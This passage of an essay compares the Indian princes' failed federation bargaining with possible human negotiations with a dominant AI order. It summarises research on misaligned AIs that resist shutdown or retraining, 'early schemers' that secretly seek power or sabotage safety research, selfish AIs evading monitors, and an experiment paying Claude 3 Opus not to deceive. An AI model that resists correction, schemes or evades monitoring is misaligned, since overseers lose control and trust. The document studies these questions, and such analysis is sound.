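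One could argue that the federation talks were not a failure for the princes. They did not want the union in the Act, and they used their power to stop it. The rulers who refused in 1939 kept their revenue, internal powers and British protection, without penalty. Copland presents the princes as significant players in Indian politics between the wars rather than British puppets. Their veto is some of the best evidence for that view, since it defeated the declared policy of two Viceroys and an Act of Parliament.

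Refusing was rational for most individual rulers, given what they knew. Joining was irreversible, while those who waited could, it seemed, still join later. The offer had improved between 1937 and 1939, so rulers could hope that it would improve again. Zetland's own doubts suggest that the princes had correctly identified the weakest part of the scheme. They were also right to suspect that an Indian government might not respect guarantees written by someone else. After 1947, the Indian government soon set aside promises that its own leaders had made.

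That last point makes it hard to show that joining would have saved the princes. A federation in 1938 would have given them two-fifths of the upper house and a few years to make allies among Indian politicians. It would also have put them in a permanent union with a party that wanted to replace autocracy with elected government. Some might have lasted longer as constitutional rulers and others might have lost their powers sooner, but nobody can say with much confidence which was more likely.

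The refusal to join looks weaker as a policy for the princes as a group. They won the argument about whether Britain could protect them inside a federation, then went on relying on British protection outside it. They had no common plan for when that protection ended, although some of them had expected it to end since 1931. Linlithgow had spent ten months extracting the match and sugar revenue from Zetland, but it was available only to rulers who joined, so the princes never received it. Their veto could keep the Act from coming fully into force, but it could not stop Britain from leaving. After Britain announced a departure date in 1947, the rulers had to bargain with Congress without a protector.

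## What does the case suggest about human coalitions facing a dominant AI order?

Suppose AI systems came to do most economic, administrative and military work, while human governments kept their legal titles and tried to negotiate with those systems as a group. Much like the princes, the governments would have recognised sovereignty but little power to defend it. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but since 2025 several researchers have written about how it might and what bargains humans could make beforehand.

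*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their governments without any AI seizing power. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. A government that could get all of these from AI would have less reason to answer to its voters, even if it still held elections. The paper compares this with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their people. British protection against revolt similarly gave the princes less reason to answer to their subjects.

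*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose control. The objection is reasonable, since the social disruption might slow the technology. It makes the scenario less certain, but it does not change how humans could bargain if it happened.

### Trade between humans and AI systems

The best-known proposal for a bargain is *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher. The paper considers AI systems that are about as capable as people but "misaligned", pursuing goals humans do not want. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, which gives the system a reason to resist. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking,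 no matter what the other does.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000. A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it.

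Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack could gain either side at most 5,000, and each side has gained more than that after 1,667 trades.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only for very patient parties. If each side values every trade 1 per cent less than the one before, all future trades together are worth only 300, and attacking still yields more. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the numbers are illustrative, but the argument works only if the parties are patient as well as able to trade. Each side must also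 expect the other to cooperate, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

Some critics worry that rights for AIs would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already settles conflicts between human rights by balancing them and giving each party a fair hearing. This is a good answer while humans control the courts and police, but a much weaker one if AI systems hold most of the power.

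### What happens when the AI no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an AI so powerful that it has nothing to gain from humans and nothing to fear from them. They think such an AI is a long way off. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave lesser tasks to them so that it could spend its time on more valuable ones.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that trade could stop protecting people well before then. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For humans, that might be worse than life before AI, because an AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials without a war.

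In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about humans will give them at most the share of its output that depends on their help. Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. Once the AI can produce more than 80 per cent of its output alone, it will not accept any deal that leaves them that well off. If humans could also destroy a tenth of its potential output, the limit would rise to 90 per cent. But the same amount of damage matters less to an AI as it becomes more productive.

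Mohseni's argument reveals a gap in the reasoning about lesser tasks. Human work could be worth something to an AI but less than people need to live on. Salib and Goldstein partly allow for this, noting that an AI short of energy might decide that humans use too much of it to be worth keeping. Mohseni also accepts a more hopeful possibility. An AI might be able to get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, who would then lose nothing if bargaining failed.

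### Deals while humans are still stronger

Other researchers hope to make deals with AIs that are still too weak to take over. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an AI that secretly wants power but expects its developer to replace it soon with a more capable system that has different goals. Humans could offer to pay it to reveal that it is misaligned or to stop sabotaging safety research. A foundation would hold the money, so the AI would not have to rely on its developer to pay.

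The early AI would have to choose between helping the humans and helping its successor. The humans would be in Britain's position, asking for help now in return for promises they might be unable to keep later. Redwood Research thinks humans have a large advantage over the later AI because they already exist and can negotiate openly. Britain had the same advantage over a future Indian government, but the princes still doubted Britain's guarantees.

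An early AI would have further reasons to doubt an offer. Its developer controls what it remembers and what information it receives, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, so the offer might be a test or a trick. The law also would not recognise the AI's property. For these reasons, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours quick payments that the AI can check and humans cannot take back. Quick payments would not work for everything humans might want to buy, because a promise never to attempt a takeover is very hard to verify at the time of payment.

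Deals with AI have had little practical testing. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models at the AI company Anthropic. They gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving them, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered a deal, the model accepted more than three-quarters of the time, and they paid the money. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection to Fish did. The result suggests that giving an AI a way to object can matter, but provides little evidence that payment does.

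### Five hypotheses from the princes' experience

Writers who compare AI with colonial India usually have the East India Company in mind. StratNews Global's *Code Not Cannons* discusses an essay by Stanger, who warns of an "AI Raj". *Code Not Cannons* argues that the Company controlled trade routes, revenue systems and infrastructure before it ruled, and that foreign technology firms might follow a similar path. An UnHerd article also compares the largest technology companies with the East India Company, and adds that automation would take away people's power to stop a government by refusing to work.

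No published work appears to use the Chamber of Princes as a model for bargaining with AI. The five hypotheses below are therefore inferences from the Chamber's history, and a single case cannot confirm them.

A group with a formal veto may be able to block a new arrangement without making itself any safer. The princes stopped the federation in 1939 but could not stop Britain from leaving in 1947. Human governments might likewise refuse to sign a treaty giving AI systems legal authority and still depend on those systems for food, electricity and defence.

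A guarantee depends on whether the guarantor later has the power and the will to keep it. Lord Zetland privately shared the princes' doubts about whether Britain could protect them, and the leaders of independent India soon set aside promises they were able to keep. Salib and Goldstein give a reason to doubt the guarantor's will. They argue that a simple right for AIs not to be switched off would be unreliable, because humans would give something up to honor it and get nothing in return. The princes' treaty rights were unreliable in much the same way once Britain no longer needed princely allies.

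Separate deals can weaken a group if the group has something the other side needs. When the Nizam of Hyderabad pursued his claim to Berar alone, the other princes suffered. Mohseni shows how separate deals could hurt human groups. If an AI can buy the same input from several of them, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A coalition that jointly controls the input can avoid this. Computer chips are an obvious candidate for such an input, but whoever controlled them might not share the benefits with everyone else.

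Delay can worsen the terms, though it did not always do so for the princes. Waiting brought them a better offer in 1939, but by 1947 they were about to lose British protection and had to settle within weeks. Mohseni similarly advises humans to secure commitments from AI while they can still halt its development. Salib and Goldstein would also rather give AIs rights too early than too late. In response to the worry that this would be irreversible, they predict that people would override the rights if AIs did something frightening enough. That prediction may reassure humans, but it would also give AIs a reason to doubt that the rights would last.

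Representatives who lack popular consent may bargain weakly. Sir Alexander Muddiman suggested in 1926 that the princes and their subjects might not want the same things. In a discussion of *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a commenter similarly argues that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their own government or for humanity. The post itself adds that people alive today cannot commit the resources of the far future. A negotiator has less to offer if it cannot bind the people it represents, as the Chamber found with its own members.

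### Where the comparison breaks down

Parliament limited how Britain could treat the princes, because ministers answered to it and had promised their critics there not to use pressure. An AI order might have no such body above it. *Co-opting the princely states* describes the relationship between the British and the princes as an unequal negotiation rather than one of master and slave. The relationship between humans and a dominant AI order could be much more unequal.

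Britain was also losing power to Congress, which is why the princes could not rely on its promises. A dominant AI order would more likely be gaining power, so it might no longer have any reason to keep its promises. The princes also had to prepare for Britain's successor, whereas an AI order might stay in power indefinitely.

The princes were autocrats who wanted to protect, among other things, their power over their subjects. Many of those subjects wanted elected government, so they could benefit from the princes' defeat. Only some of what the princes lost is therefore a warning for humanity. An elected government negotiating with AI systems would have a much better claim to speak for its people than the princes had, but it could lose that claim if it came to depend on those systems to stay in power.

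Humans would also begin from a stronger position. By the 1920s the princes' states had been under British supremacy for a century, while people today build AI systems, own the computers they run on and decide how to train them. The Chamber's history is more useful for understanding how a group bargains after losing control than how it keeps control.

*Against Coercion (2026)* expects several distinct AI systems rather than one, built on different designs and in different countries. It argues that they would keep an agreement with humans partly because it would protect them from one another. Competition among AIs could also get people better terms, since a system that needed human help might have to offer more than its rivals. But competition between powers does not always last. Many Indian rulers could no longer choose between rival protectors after the British defeated the Marathas.

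A human coalition may also find it hard to tell how many AI parties it faces. *How to Count AIs (2026)* describes two hypothetical copies of the same model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. It would be difficult to know whether they would cooperate or compete. The coalition could make an agreement with one copy without knowing whether it bound the others. The princes at least knew they were dealing with the British government, even when Delhi and London disagreed.

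An AI, unlike a British minister, might be designed to keep its commitments. *Full-Stack Alignment (2025)* suggests that AI negotiators could commit themselves to values that would guide them in situations no contract had foreseen. If this worked, it would remove much of the problem that defeated the federation talks, but the paper leaves open how anyone could detect an AI that only pretended to hold those values.

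But such an AI would also have to survive competition. Mohseni considers a population in which some AIs leave humans a share of resources, others keep everything, and AIs spread faster the more they keep. Suppose the generous AIs give up 20 per cent. If monitors catch 30 per cent of the selfish ones and confiscate half of what those caught hold, the selfish AIs lose only 15 per cent on average, so they still spread faster. If the monitors are themselves AIs, they may also become less reliable as the selfish ones multiply.

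The most serious difference is that AI systems might not need human consent. The princes had a veto over the federation only because Parliament had written one into the Act. A powerful AI order might not recognise such a rule, or might keep it but stop acting through the institutions it governed.

### Which hypotheses survive

The hypothesis about guarantees holds up best, because it does not depend on the princes being autocrats or on whether the guarantor is growing weaker or stronger. Many AI systems would help only if some were able and willing to punish one that broke its promise. An AI built to keep its word would be the best solution, but people would need a way to verify that it would before they depended on it. A law to protect humans would have the same problem because, as Mohseni argues, someone would still have to enforce it after people had lost the power to do so.

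Only part of the hypothesis about vetoes holds. If AI systems did not need human consent, a formal veto might not block anything. People would still depend on the systems they had refused, so a veto would be of little use until they had another source of safety. The power to withhold chips or electricity would be more useful than a legal veto, as long as the AI could not get them elsewhere.

The hypothesis about separate deals also holds only while humans control something that AI systems need. Economic theory supports it better than the princes' history does, since the Chamber had little to withhold in the 1920s. If several AIs were competing, a separate deal with one might be a sensible way to gain an ally. Such a deal would be more dangerous if the AIs could coordinate and the human groups could not.

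Whether delay is harmful depends on which side is gaining strength. If AI becomes steadily less dependent on people, they should expect worse terms later. If progress stalls, or researchers learn how to verify an AI's commitments, waiting could be wise. Recent offers may be a poor guide to which side is gaining, since the offers to the princes were still improving a few months before the war ended the talks.

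The hypothesis about consent is the weakest. Consent mattered in India because Congress could appeal to the princes' subjects and because British officials had to consider opinion in British India. An AI order might treat human negotiators the same whether or not they had been elected. Consent could still help a human coalition hold together and carry out its agreements, but the princes' history provides little evidence either way.
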